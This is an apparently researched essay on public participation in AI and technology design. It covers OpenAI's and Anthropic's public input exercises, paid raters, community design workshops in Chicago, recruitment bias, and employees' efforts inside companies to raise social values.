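OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Its chain of command places OpenAI's rules above instructions from developers who build products on the models, and generally places developers' instructions above those of users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people and a wish for much broader public input.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their views in their own language. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and generated four answers to each, rather than asking participants to read the Model Spec. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranked the answers, gave reasons and wrote criteria for a good answer.

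To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If OpenAI calculated the 80% agreement over pairs of answers, random ranking would already score 50%. The ranker had also learned from human preference data in earlier training, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it read the rules. It may therefore have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people tend to like, rather than because of the Model Spec's wording. An average can also hide strong objections to a few rules, and participants disagreed most on a small number of sensitive subjects.

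OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the text and tested whether the ranker then agreed with people more often. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The second method was slower but caught points the first missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

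OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. Staff weighed them against safety policy, product plans and risks that a participant could not see in a single conversation, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the chain of command. The participants therefore had the least influence over the rules that developers and users cannot override. OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

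Anthropic's participants could write rules, but most of those rules governed only an experimental model. OpenAI's participants could only react to examples, but the company promised to include the resulting changes in the next release of the Model Spec, the document that guides its products. Changing the document does not guarantee a change in the chatbot, since OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully follow it.

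Both companies published their data, and OpenAI also described proposals it had turned down. Outsiders can therefore check some of the choices, which was not possible in many of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. But neither exercise entitled participants to a reply, whereas Amsterdam's Participation Council was at least entitled to have its advice explicitly considered.

### The rules in force in late 2026

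It is unclear whether public input contributed to the documents that describe how the two companies' chatbots should behave. OpenAI released a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026, based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that it revised the document because its models are becoming more capable and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. In March 2026, OpenAI had said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was investing in public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment. That statement shows an intention to listen, but it does not connect any participant's ranking to a sentence in the October document.

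OpenAI said that it writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct its models (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. He also noticed that OpenAI had retired passages telling models to love humanity and be curious, which it classed as style guidance, and he objected that loving humanity is not a style. Members of the public could have discussed whether it is without technical knowledge.

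Anthropic has also written a new constitution since the 2023 exercise. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond" as well as several Claude models. "Beyond" could mean members of the public, invited experts or both. Anthropic was free to drop the disability principle when it rewrote the text, because the people who had proposed it had no right to decide on later versions.

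Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a consultation on a broader subject, in which the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. About 80 times as many people took part as had voted on Polis, but all of them were users. Many wanted more time for life outside work, which doesn't help a developer decide how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion. Anthropic also chose the question, and a larger sample only makes the answer to that question more precise.

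### The people who are paid to judge answers

Raters give developers detailed information about which answers people prefer, but they usually apply rules that someone else has written. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's first Model Spec served as a guideline for researchers and "AI trainers" who produce data for RLHF. Suppose the guideline requires raters to prefer a neutral answer about a strike, and a rater who has been on strike thinks neutrality favours the employer. If she marks the answer she prefers instead of following the guideline, a quality check may record her disagreement as an error.

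Survey participants voted on the principles for Anthropic's public constitution, and paid raters then compared the finished models. For each pair of the three models, the raters made 500 comparisons, each time talking to two models at once and choosing the response they preferred. They worked in the United States and earned at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. Their 1,500 judgements were used to measure the effects of the two constitutions, but the raters had no say in the wording of either.

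Conditions elsewhere are often worse. Peter and Devlin, drawing on research published between 2019 and 2023, report that companies often outsource annotation to marginalised groups who work in poor conditions. Unrealistic workloads and strict quality requirements can lead to unpaid overtime when work falls short. Annotators therefore tend to give the answers they think the client expects instead of their own.

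The common proposal to make chatbots more representative by hiring a more diverse group of raters is weaker if those raters are paid only for matching one set of guidelines. A company that recruits people in Nairobi, Manila and Pittsburgh on those terms will mostly learn how well they can apply the guidelines. Peter and Devlin cite a recommendation that developers record the conditions in which annotators worked when combining their data. Such a record would help others interpret the ratings, but it would not give raters any power over the rules.

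Sloane and colleagues classed this kind of contribution as participation through work, which people should at least consent to and be paid for. A fair wage would meet part of that demand without changing who makes the decisions. To give raters influence as well, a company could let them challenge a guideline without losing pay and require the staff who wrote it to respond. Raters can do this well because they see hundreds of cases in which a rule produces a bad result, whereas a survey participant may see only the rule.

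### Why companies ask, and why they keep the decision

Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and subject experts for *Going public*. The interviewees thought participation could help produce AI that benefits society, despite the obstacles they met in commercial labs. The later exercises by Anthropic and OpenAI fit the study's finding that participation was piecemeal, since small research teams ran them and the companies kept the final decisions. Both companies publicised their work, however, which fits less well with the finding that labs had no incentive to be open about participation.

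Companies may consult people partly for publicity. Young and colleagues, quoted by Peter and Devlin, argue that public participation in writing rules gives large AI companies "a degree of political legitimacy" while the companies keep control of their models. Huang and colleagues, aware of this danger, avoided claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public, though a company's marketing department might be less careful. They also warned that the exercise could distract from public input into how AI companies are run.

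The companies have reasonable arguments for keeping the final decision. A global product cannot put every rule to a vote. Sorting 275 short statements from one country took more than 38,000 votes, and the result still did not settle which principle should prevail when two conflicted. Rules also affect one another, and a participant who favours fewer restrictions on sexual content may not have considered how the company would protect children. OpenAI lists this among the limits of asking about examples in isolation. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that no system could match everyone's preferences at once, as Peter and Devlin note.

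The company also remains legally responsible. If survey participants voted for a permissive rule on medical advice and someone died after following the chatbot's advice, the family would sue the company, not the participants. The October 2025 Model Spec's goals included protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". A board would struggle to justify to a court why it had given an anonymous panel binding control of safety rules.

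These arguments justify some kind of company veto, but not every limit on the two exercises. A company can keep a veto and still agree in advance to answer each popular proposal, publish its reasons and show participants the final wording. It could also give a panel a binding vote on one narrow matter where the legal risk is small, such as the default length of a political answer. A rule that embarrasses the company may be good for users, so outsiders need to know whether the company rejected a proposal to protect its reputation or to protect the public.

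### When nobody knows what the model will be used for

A foundation model, a large model that other organisations adapt to many uses, makes participation difficult even for a company that wants to share power. *Participation in the age of foundation models*, by Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, examines this problem. Participatory methods usually depend on a particular setting, where people can say what would help or harm them. The developer doesn't know most of the settings in which the model will be used, so it cannot identify everyone who should take part. Suresh and colleagues conclude that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model that is supposed to suit every purpose.

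If the housing association from the earlier example uses a general chatbot to write letters about rent arrears, the chatbot affects its tenants, but the company that trained it has never heard of them. If the company had surveyed some of them, it would probably have asked whether a chatbot should be polite or honest. The tenants would have said yes to both, and even if the chatbot met both wishes, the association could still use it to write them eviction letters.

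Suresh and colleagues propose dividing participation among three layers. The foundation is the general model. Above it is a "subfloor" for one field, where stakeholders develop shared technical tools, standards and governance. The "surface" is a particular application, and the affected communities help to shape how it is used. The paper works through examples in clinical care, financial services and journalism. In housing, tenants' unions, landlords and debt charities could build a shared set of test cases at the subfloor, including letters that a chatbot must refuse to send without human review. At the surface, the tenants of one association could then decide whether the chatbot should write arrears letters at all.

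The middle layer would spare 50 associations from each repeating the same work, and it gives people a concrete subject to discuss. But it has only as much power as the organisations around it accept. A landlord could ignore the shared standards unless a regulator or a contract required them. The company could also change the foundation model overnight and cause the housing tests to fail, and a tenants' union in one country could do little to stop it. The proposal lets people participate where they can use their knowledge, but someone still has to make the results binding.

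In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) suggests gathering public feedback on experiences with AI and turning it into evaluations, or systematic tests of how systems perform. This reduces the need to predict every use, since people can report problems after they encounter them. Dai argues that decision makers seldom listen to the public but that evaluations can influence consequential decisions. A hundred reports of misleading arrears letters would be harder to dismiss than one complaint. But by then a hundred households would have received the letters, and many others might not know that a chatbot had written theirs.

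### The case for decentralised alignment

Peter and Devlin argue that alignment, the process of adjusting a model to match chosen values, concentrates power in the companies that perform it, since those companies decide which views their models repeat or suppress. Inviting more people to contribute data doesn't change this. Peter and Devlin compare several projects, from discussion groups with 44 participants to a survey of around 15,000 people in five countries, and find that none gave participants power over a model's final configuration.

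They want alignment to depend on context, allow for conflicting values and involve the people affected. To show that this would mean different things for different systems, they describe two imaginary ones, a chatbot that informs voters before an election and a model that generates dialogue for video game characters.

For the voting chatbot, Peter and Devlin recommend shared control by democratic institutions. Political parties, citizens and independent monitors would help design it, and it would present a range of reasonable views on each issue. Peter and Devlin don't want each party to run its own version, because voters might then hear only opinions they already hold. They accept that a central authority may have to decide when the participants cannot agree. RLHF might suit this system despite its cost, because it tends to make answers more uniform.

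For the game, they recommend that each community control how characters based on it speak. A community could use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train a small set of adjustments to a general model, which takes far less computing power than retraining the whole model. It would then license the adjustments to game studios, and could withdraw the licence if it found a storyline disrespectful. Members who disagreed with their community's version could make their own. Māori organisations license data about their language in a similar way.

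The licence would give the community a real decision right, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave its participants. But it would cover only the community's own adjustments. A studio that disliked the terms could write the dialogue with an ordinary chatbot, unless the law prohibited this or its customers or writers objected. The community would also depend on a base model that another company had trained and that might still contain stereotypes. Peter and Devlin acknowledge that many communities lack the money and expertise for such work, and that a group could use control of its own model to promote violence against others. Nobody has yet tested either of their systems, so it is uncertain whether communities would find the results acceptable or studios would pay for them.

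## Design workshops and the people they leave out

A design workshop reaches far fewer people than the online consultations run by Anthropic and OpenAI, but it gives them more room to explain themselves. Participants spend a few hours with designers, discussing a problem and sketching possible solutions. In *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design*, Harrington, Erete and Piper (2019) re-examined two series of workshops they had run in Chicago. They argue that the usual format reflects the habits of white, young and well-off people and can marginalize others further.

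### Two series of workshops in Chicago

The first series, on health, took place at a residential centre for older people in a mostly Black neighbourhood. Thirteen African-American residents took part, all aged 65 to 79 and with incomes below $20,000 a year. The researchers paid them for each workshop. In five two-hour sessions they made collages about health, photographed their surroundings, wrote questions beginning "How might we", brainstormed answers and built paper models of their ideas. The researchers adjusted the activities each week in response to residents' comments.

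The second series consisted of two three-hour workshops on civic technology, such as the "smart" systems that cities use to collect data and allocate services. Local non-profits recruited 55 people in two neighbourhoods. In groups of four to eight, the participants marked their neighbourhood's strengths, problems and gaps in technology on a large map, ranked the problems and brainstormed solutions.

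Designers often ask people to do "blue sky" brainstorming, as if money and rules were no obstacle. The older residents found this unhelpful, because lack of money was one reason they struggled to stay healthy. They wanted solutions they could carry out themselves, since institutions had ignored their requests before. One of their paper models was a petition to the housing authority for better living conditions. Harrington and colleagues welcomed it as a legitimate design even though it involved no technology, but they do not report that anyone submitted it.

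The materials also caused offence. The researchers had chosen markers, coloured pencils and sketching paper because residents already did arts and crafts at the centre, but several felt belittled and asked whether the team thought them incapable of expressing ideas like educated people. "It might make sense to you but it don't make sense to us," one said. The collages went better, partly because the team had brought local magazines.

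Many residents also distrusted Northwestern, the university behind the health workshops. They remembered it using Black people in studies while denying them medical care. One mentioned the Tuskegee study, in which researchers deceived Black men into believing they were being treated for syphilis. Others had filled in surveys for years and never heard what happened to their answers. At a civic workshop, a woman objected that the event was "a research project" for DePaul University, which employed one of the researchers.

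This distrust affected what people were willing to say. The older residents had mould in their carpets but feared that if they complained too much, they might be unable to renew their leases. At first they associated the researchers with building management and government agencies. In the civic workshops, audio recordings captured people telling a neighbour details they did not share with the whole table. A designer working only from the group's sticky notes would have missed those details.

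Some of the older residents also said the workshops gave them a sense of ownership. These accounts are good evidence of how the participants felt, but weaker evidence for the claim about white, middle-class culture, because Harrington and colleagues did not run the same activities with a richer group. Richer participants might also have disliked the coloured pencils.

### How people drop out before the first meeting

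*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examines how participatory AI projects find their participants, based on an analysis of 37 projects and interviews with five researchers. A project can appear in several rows of the table.

| What the project did | Projects out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Recruited through organisations, such as charities or universities | 22 |
| Recruited through media, websites, posters or online work platforms | 17 |
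| Recruited through personal networks | 10 |
| Recruited at events | 6 |
| Involved people who would use the system | 24 |
| Involved people about whom the system makes decisions | 14 |
| Had researchers start the recruitment | 24 |
| Had participants start it | 5 |
| Documented how it recruited every group | 17 |

Kim and colleagues chose the projects for variety, so the counts do not show how common each practice is across the field. Still, users appear much more often than the people a system is used to judge. A team building software for caseworkers can find caseworkers through their employer, but the employer may be reluctant to introduce the team to dissatisfied clients.

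All five interviewees relied heavily on people they already knew. Approaching strangers had mixed results. One interviewee described a colleague who emailed dozens of local non-profits but started no collaborations. Another kept trying strangers because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people". A third had left out a relevant group because ethics approval and other arrangements could have added years to the study. The interviewees were researchers whom Kim's team knew, so they may depend on personal contacts more than most researchers do.

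Bondre, in an opinion piece on participatory AI, argues that recruiting whoever is easiest to reach favours educated, tech-savvy people, while organisers claim to represent a broader community. This bias could be widespread, because project leads chose most of the participants in nearly all the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. Working with local partners does not necessarily remove it. The Chicago civic workshops were about lower-income Black and Latino communities, but of the 37 participants who completed a survey, 34 had some college education and only one identified as Latino. Their average household income was between $60,000 and $69,000. The 18 participants who skipped the survey may have been different.

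Time is another obstacle. The health workshops took ten hours, which a retired person living in the building could spare more easily than a cleaner who works evenings. Pay alone does not solve this, since about a third of the paid participants in the Pittsburgh food charity's project still dropped out.

There is less evidence about language and disability. Lupetti and colleagues list language, location, money and time among the barriers that participatory design has not addressed. Harrington and colleagues do not mention interpreters or materials in Spanish, so language may have kept some Latino residents away, but so may the choice of neighbourhoods or partners. A blind person cannot read sticky notes on a printed map, and someone who struggles to walk may find it hard to photograph a neighbourhood. Moving a workshop online would help some disabled people and exclude others. Only seven of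 the 13 older residents reported going online once a month.

### Status and vocabulary at the table

People who do attend may not take part on equal terms. During the mapping exercise, a Black small-business owner asked, "What is mapping?" A white teacher at the same table seemed surprised by the question. The moment may have been friendly, since people laughed about the pink and coral sticky notes, but the business owner had to ask in front of everyone how to do a task the teacher already understood. When the facilitators requested technical solutions, some residents replied that they "were not techie". They knew a great deal about shootings, rising rents and the lack of grocery shops, but the request made that knowledge seem less relevant.

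Participants may also have reasons to protect one another. Harrington and colleagues noticed that residents avoided discussing causes of local problems that might implicate people they knew, because this could damage relationships or put someone in danger. The researchers' city partners included police and council members, which probably did not help residents speak openly. A facilitator who presses for "honest" stories can therefore do harm, and the researchers advise letting people choose what to tell.

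In *Who Gets to Future?* (2019), Tran O'Leary, Zewde and colleagues studied design methods in Africatown, a Black neighbourhood facing gentrification. Harrington and colleagues cite the study's finding that residents had to adopt designers' language to be taken seriously. Tran O'Leary and colleagues also warn that community engagement can help legitimise the displacement of Black residents.

### The work of explaining one's own hardship

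In *Getting Ourselves Together*, Pierre, Crooks and colleagues (2021) describe an epistemic burden on people who do speak. It arises when researchers ask disadvantaged people to explain or prove the injustice they face, and it takes three forms. People put energy into educating outsiders that they could have put into their own work. The outsiders may dismiss them as inarticulate, angry or unreasonable. The outsiders also get the recognition for anything they learn.

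Four of the five authors had contributed to the problem. In 2014, after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, they began studying official records of police killings in Los Angeles County. They invited the public to their campus to help interpret the data, and more than 50 people came. Local groups had already been going door to door to collect accounts of police violence. Two of these groups wanted to abolish the institutions that produced the police data, so they did not want better data. The researchers still concentrated on the official records. They later gained publications, grants and stronger job applications, while the organisers had spent their time teaching academics in a place that at least one organiser considered hostile.

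In March 2020, students on a later project interviewed an organiser from a youth group that had taken part in the earlier work. Families of people killed by police had led the group's successful campaign to make reports of such killings available through public records requests, and volunteers had copied the reports into a database. Academics and journalists then used the database without crediting the group, and often left out the victims' names. The organiser said academics' grant-funded projects had "completely wiped away all the work the families had been doing".

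One interview and the researchers' criticism of their own project show that a burden can outlast the workshop and make the next invitation less welcome, though they cannot show how common such experiences are. A recruiter may then describe a community as hard to reach when its members have had enough of taking part. Kim and colleagues recommend that researchers document refusals, which would help show who is missing and why.

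### People whom nobody thinks to invite

Workshop organisers usually look for future users or a clearly affected community. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) studied people with a less direct connection, such as those whose writing or labour helps to train a model. They call these people secondary stakeholders because they influence AI systems and are affected by them without a direct contract.

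Ajmani and colleagues interviewed three AI researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They analysed the interviews with a ladder adapted from Arnstein's. People on the lowest rung know enough to decide whether to take part. On the next rung they can freely agree or refuse, and on the top rung they have agency, meaning they can shape the outcome. Ajmani and colleagues argue that nobody can reach a higher rung without the ones below it.

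From the interviews they drew three typical figures:

- *Reluctant data contributors* would withdraw their data if they could. One volunteer moderator knew that companies were training language models on her online community's posts, but her only way to refuse was to leave the community.
- *Unsupported activists* campaign for better terms, often after bad experiences as workers. One had labelled images for pay until a task involving photographs of border crossings made her ask what the data was for.
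- *Well-intentioned practitioners* want to inform people and obtain their consent, but cannot do so for everyone in a huge dataset. One wrote blog posts for the public about language models and found the effort "hollow".

The moderator's case shows that information alone gives people little power. Inviting her to a workshop would not have helped much either, since thousands of other contributors would still have been left out. A setting that let each person keep their posts out of training data would give all of them a small decision right without anyone having to attend a meeting. One data worker, who labelled therapy sessions for a mental-health company, had a similar right to decline sessions she found too distressing. By contrast, a paid moderator who had been told only that her job might be "slightly challenging" had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country.

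Ajmani and colleagues probably missed the least informed contributors, because they recruited through researchers' chat groups, activists' mailing lists and moderators' forums, where people are likely to know that their data trains AI.

### Whether a few people can speak for a group

Suppose the housing association invites 12 tenants to discuss its rent-arrears software. If one of them cannot understand the warning letter, the association has found a problem it can fix without asking whether she is typical. But the 12 cannot accept early evictions on behalf of the other 988 households unless those households have given them a mandate. One of Kim's interviewees thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than leaving a group out. That is reasonable when a team is looking for problems, but not when it needs the whole group's consent.

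The method of choosing participants affects both what they know and whom they can claim to represent.

| Method | Who chooses | Whom it favours | Whom it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Chance, then each person who accepts or declines | People with free time and some trust in the organiser | Small groups, and people who ignore official letters |
| Community nomination | An organisation or its members | Active members and people on good terms with leaders | Critics, newcomers and people who belong to no organisation |
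| Targeted recruitment | The organiser | Groups that the organiser already considers important | Groups that have not occurred to the organiser |

Random selection stops an organiser from picking people they expect to be supportive, but those selected can still decline. Say the association writes to 200 households at random, 60 of them retired. If 20 retired tenants accept and only ten others do, retired people are 30% of those invited but two-thirds of the volunteers. The association can correct this by drawing four retired tenants and eight others for its 12 seats, but all 12 will still be people who trusted the letter enough to answer it. A random draw can also miss small groups. If one household in 20 includes a deaf person, a random draw of 12 households will contain none of them more than half the time.

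Delegates nominated by an organisation can have a mandate from its members, especially if those members elect them and can replace them. They can also speak more frankly, because a delegate with an organisation behind her is harder to punish than a lone tenant. But an organisation may not represent everyone affected. UTOPIA, a Scandinavian union project on newspaper technology in the 1980s, left out the typists. An organiser who chooses which organisation may nominate delegates also keeps much of the control.

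Targeted recruitment is the surest way to hear from the deaf tenants, or from people the software has wrongly flagged. They would bring knowledge that the other methods might miss, but would have no authority to agree to anything for their neighbours. The association could recruit them to find out what is wrong with the software, then ask elected delegates whether to keep it.

### What payment, partners and time can change

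Paying participants is fair, and it removes one barrier to attending. None of these studies compared paid with unpaid workshops, so they cannot show who attends because of it. One of Kim's interviewees advised mentioning pay when approaching strangers, but noticed that the offer could sound like marketing research. Harrington and colleagues suggest paying residents as co-designers. Pierre and colleagues propose that researchers include money for community organisations in their grant applications and name organisers as co-authors. These measures would share the rewards of research more equally, but people who are paid or named as co-authors may still have no say over whether a system goes ahead.

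There is better evidence that community partners help with recruitment. Kim's interviewees found that organisations with roots in a community could introduce them to people they would not otherwise have met. In Chicago, 14 people came to the first civic workshop and 41 to the second, and Harrington and colleagues attribute the increase to the second workshop having more partners. Partners can still judge things differently from the people they serve. For example, the centre's service coordinator had helped to plan the activities that the older residents compared to primary school.

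Longer relationships can build enough trust for workshops to begin. Before the health workshops, team members spent several months volunteering at the centre, handing out food and attending meetings. Residents said they agreed to take part because they wanted to support the lead researcher, a young Black woman in higher education, but some still suspected that the research served her career more than their neighbourhood. The team later gave residents a one-page summary of the results, which at least addressed the complaint about never hearing back.

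Relationships also tend to end with the project. Three of Kim's five interviewees had built algorithms for non-profits that no longer used them, sometimes because the researchers had moved to another university or the non-profit had changed how it collected data. Some partners gained other benefits, such as funding or better data collection, but they could have received these without any power over the algorithm.

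Letting participants set the agenda is the remedy most directly connected to influence. Bondre describes a project on feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender, in which researchers built datasets and models with activists who were already recording such deaths. The activists helped decide which killings the definition should cover, and so what the models would count. In Bondre's Danish example, by contrast, data scientists working on municipal job placement assumed the task was to build an algorithm for profiling individuals, while caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation.

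Agreeing on an agenda with a community's leaders does not guarantee that other members will want it. In Chicago, the researchers spent months settling the civic project's questions with local leaders, yet they still asked the people who came to the workshops for technical solutions that many did not want. Funding makes such requests hard to drop. Harrington and colleagues point out that much research in their field depends on funders who favour computing and engineering, and Bondre adds that a team will find it hard to conclude "don't build this" when its budget and timetable were planned around a product.

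Participants who control a workshop's agenda also cannot get changes that the organiser has no power to make. The older residents were free to design a petition instead of an app, but the researchers could not replace a carpet or guarantee a lease. The civic workshops led to something more lasting, an annual grant for small, community-led non-profits working on local technology problems. Their lead researcher used the findings to argue for the grant and later joined the board of the committee that runs it. An organisation that wins the grant can start with a problem its own members have chosen, without waiting for a university to invite them to a workshop.

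## Designers and engineers who speak for affected people inside companies

Affected people can speak for themselves at a workshop, but usually only employees take part when a software company decides which features to build and when to launch them. Affected people then depend on one of those employees to raise their interests. Values work is the everyday effort of designers and engineers to raise social values such as privacy, argue for them and build them into software. User-experience (UX) professionals, who study how people use a product and design its screens, often do this work. In some of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, they also mediated between stakeholders and engineers.

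### Soft resistance at technology companies

*Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work* (2021), by Richmond Wong, examines how UX professionals at large American technology companies tried to change their employers as well as the products. Wong interviewed them, observed meetups and sorted their tactics by goal: making room for UX expertise on values, making values visible and relevant to colleagues, and changing how the organisation works. Wong's earlier dissertation, *Values by Design Imaginaries* (2020), describes such tactics in more detail, drawing on meetups in the San Francisco Bay Area and interviews with 12 UX professionals who already saw values as part of their job.

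One of the 12, whom Wong calls Britney, did research for a company that sells business software. Its users were employees of the company's clients, and they had to spend most of the working day in it. Britney cared about their wellbeing but did not expect that concern to persuade product managers, who control what goes into a product. So she warned them that a change could bring bad press and make clients lose trust in the company. Another researcher, Laura, who worked on educational software, found that product teams listened only for a while when she told them something was bad for users, but were ready to talk once she added that it was losing the company money.

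| Tactic | Example | What it challenged | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recasting harm as a business risk | Britney's warning about bad press | Ignoring the people who use the product but don't buy it | Revenue and reputation as the reasons to act |
| Bringing users' stories to colleagues | A report that presented contract workers as skilled people rather than cheap labour | Colleagues' picture of the users | The workers' position as users of a commercial product |
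| Widening the research | Laura's effort to recruit students from tribal colleges | The habit of studying only the most profitable users | The need for a large enough market |
| Recording "ethical debt" | Laura's list of changes that her team had put off, kept in software for tracking bugs | The definition of a defect | The company's reliance on things it can count |

Wong calls this resistance soft because it is partial. UX professionals contest some of the company's priorities by appealing to its other priorities. Britney objected to a product that served clients at the expense of the clients' workers, but her argument relied on the company's wish to protect its revenue. A manager who accepted that argument would have agreed only to avoid bad press, and would have no reason to stop the next harmful feature if journalists were unlikely to notice it.

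Laura met the same limit when a marketing colleague told her that tribal colleges had too few students to justify the expense of marketing to them. She considered grouping these students with rural students, a larger market. That might have kept them in the research, but it would have made their particular needs easier to overlook.

Wong still thinks that soft tactics can bring about change, and some interviewees reported successes. One designer's colleagues began asking for advice on features that affected transgender people. But companies can easily reverse such gains. At one business-software company, an accessibility team could require changes to products. Some colleagues came to see its members as "accessibility police", and the company reduced the team's role to making recommendations.

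Open refusal did not work either. Francine, an accessibility engineer at the same company, learned that a client seeking help with accessibility features was involved in harming migrant families at the US–Mexico border. She and a colleague drafted a letter of objection for the company's internal social network, but management stopped them from posting it and hired a contractor to do the work. Wong's *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) returns to Francine's case to show that tools, researchers' usual remedy, do not address differences in power or the influence of business priorities.

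### When ordinary work opens the discussion

Sometimes a routine task leads a team to discuss values, so nobody has to resist. In *Finding Values Levers*, Shilton (2013) calls such a task a values lever if it opens a new conversation about social values and also encourages the team to agree on those values as design criteria. She identified these levers by taking part in and observing a laboratory that was writing software to track people's locations and habits through their phones, and a project that was designing a future internet architecture.

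Suppose the laboratory's engineers test the tracking software on their own phones. One of them notices that a week of data reveals her visits to a doctor, and the team agrees to delete detailed locations after a day. Testing was already part of their job, but it led them to treat privacy as a requirement rather than an abstract principle.

Levers need support from people with standing in the team, such as the laboratory leaders and advocates who, Shilton writes, can enable and strengthen them. Both projects were academic, so the engineers probably had less reason than a company's staff to worry about sales. In a company, the conversation may start without leading to agreement. Henry, a designer in Wong's study, asked product managers, engineers and a director to imagine their product in an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong. They easily thought of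 nightmares but then dismissed them, and Henry saw no change to the product as a result. He still thought the exercise could help build consensus, which might matter later.

### From a worker's complaint to a product metric

Translating a concern into business language can change what it means. Wong's interviewee Cecilia worried about software that let employers track workers by GPS. In an invented example that starts from a similar problem, a company sells an app that repair firms use to manage their technicians, and a UX researcher interviews one of the technicians.

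| Step | What someone says or writes | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | "My manager asked why I was at a clinic at lunch. I want to decide when he can see me." | Nothing yet |
| Research report | Technicians feel uneasy about tracking during breaks. | The manager's question and the technician's wish to decide |
| Pitch to the product manager | Uneasy technicians may switch tracking off, and clients may then cancel. | The technicians' privacy as a reason in itself |
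| Task for the engineers | Show an icon when tracking is on, and explain why it is useful. | Any change to when tracking happens |
| Quarterly metric | Raise the share of technicians with tracking on from 70% to 90%. | The possibility that a technician has a good reason to switch it off |

The technician asked for control over tracking, and the team now has a target for getting more people to leave it on. Each step that led there was reasonable by itself. The researcher had to summarise many interviews, the product manager needed a business reason, and the engineers needed a task they could finish. But if a repair firm orders all its technicians to keep tracking on, the team will beat its target even though the technician has lost the only choice he had.

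A better metric would be minutes of tracking outside paid hours, with a target of zero. It would protect the technician's lunch break, but he still couldn't decide when his manager sees him, and that request is hard to express as a number. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) warns that AI ethics practices built on quantification risk marginalising lived experience. He proposes technical practices that make their own limits clear. The team could keep the technician's words beside the metric and list the parts of his complaint that it doesn't measure.

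Cecilia considered two remedies for the real software: telling workers when tracking was on and making the default location less precise. She kept raising the subject with colleagues but never formally recommended either one, and later wondered whether she should have pushed harder.

### What engineers could and could not stop

Engineers may be better placed than UX staff to insist, since they write the code and are often hard to replace. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers about their ethical concerns and what they had done about them. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 respondents), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

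The researchers also sorted concerns by how much of the organisation's business they called into question. Concerns that called more of it into question were harder to resolve.

| Scope | An engineer's concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a safety simulation for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounded GPS coordinates that could deny people flood insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
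| A product | Telecoms equipment that he suspected a client used for government surveillance | He felt powerless because it was already in use |
| The whole business | Payday lending | He saw no point in objecting, since he would have been asking the founders to close the company |

Even when managers agreed with an engineer's concern, they could refuse a small change. One engineer's manager wanted an app to show where staff were at all times, although most staff had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested switching tracking off whenever someone left the work site. The manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused the change because it was too much work.

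Some objections succeeded. An engineer working on hospital software refused to put patients at risk by rushing out an update, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. A machine-learning researcher worried that a system for identifying faces would enable surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build one that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, partly by arguing that the team was too small for the harder task. Like Britney's warning, that argument depended on circumstances, and it would lose its force if the company hired more people.

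Quitting had mixed results. One client cancelled a project after a contractor left, but another respondent said the company hired a replacement. Many engineers could not afford to quit. They mentioned dependants, high prices and medical conditions, and one explained that Indian engineers on American H-1B work visas may have to leave the country if they don't find a new job quickly. Whether an engineer refuses to build a harmful feature can therefore depend more on their savings than on how much harm it would do.

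Widder and colleagues recruited people who had concerns and chose to report them, so their figures cannot show how common such concerns are. A larger survey suggests they are widespread. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The figure comes from a paper by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, based on a survey that the research firm RIWI conducted in 2024. But a developer can feel regret without ever having objected, and regret may come too late for the people a product has harmed.

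### Ethics staff and the risks they take

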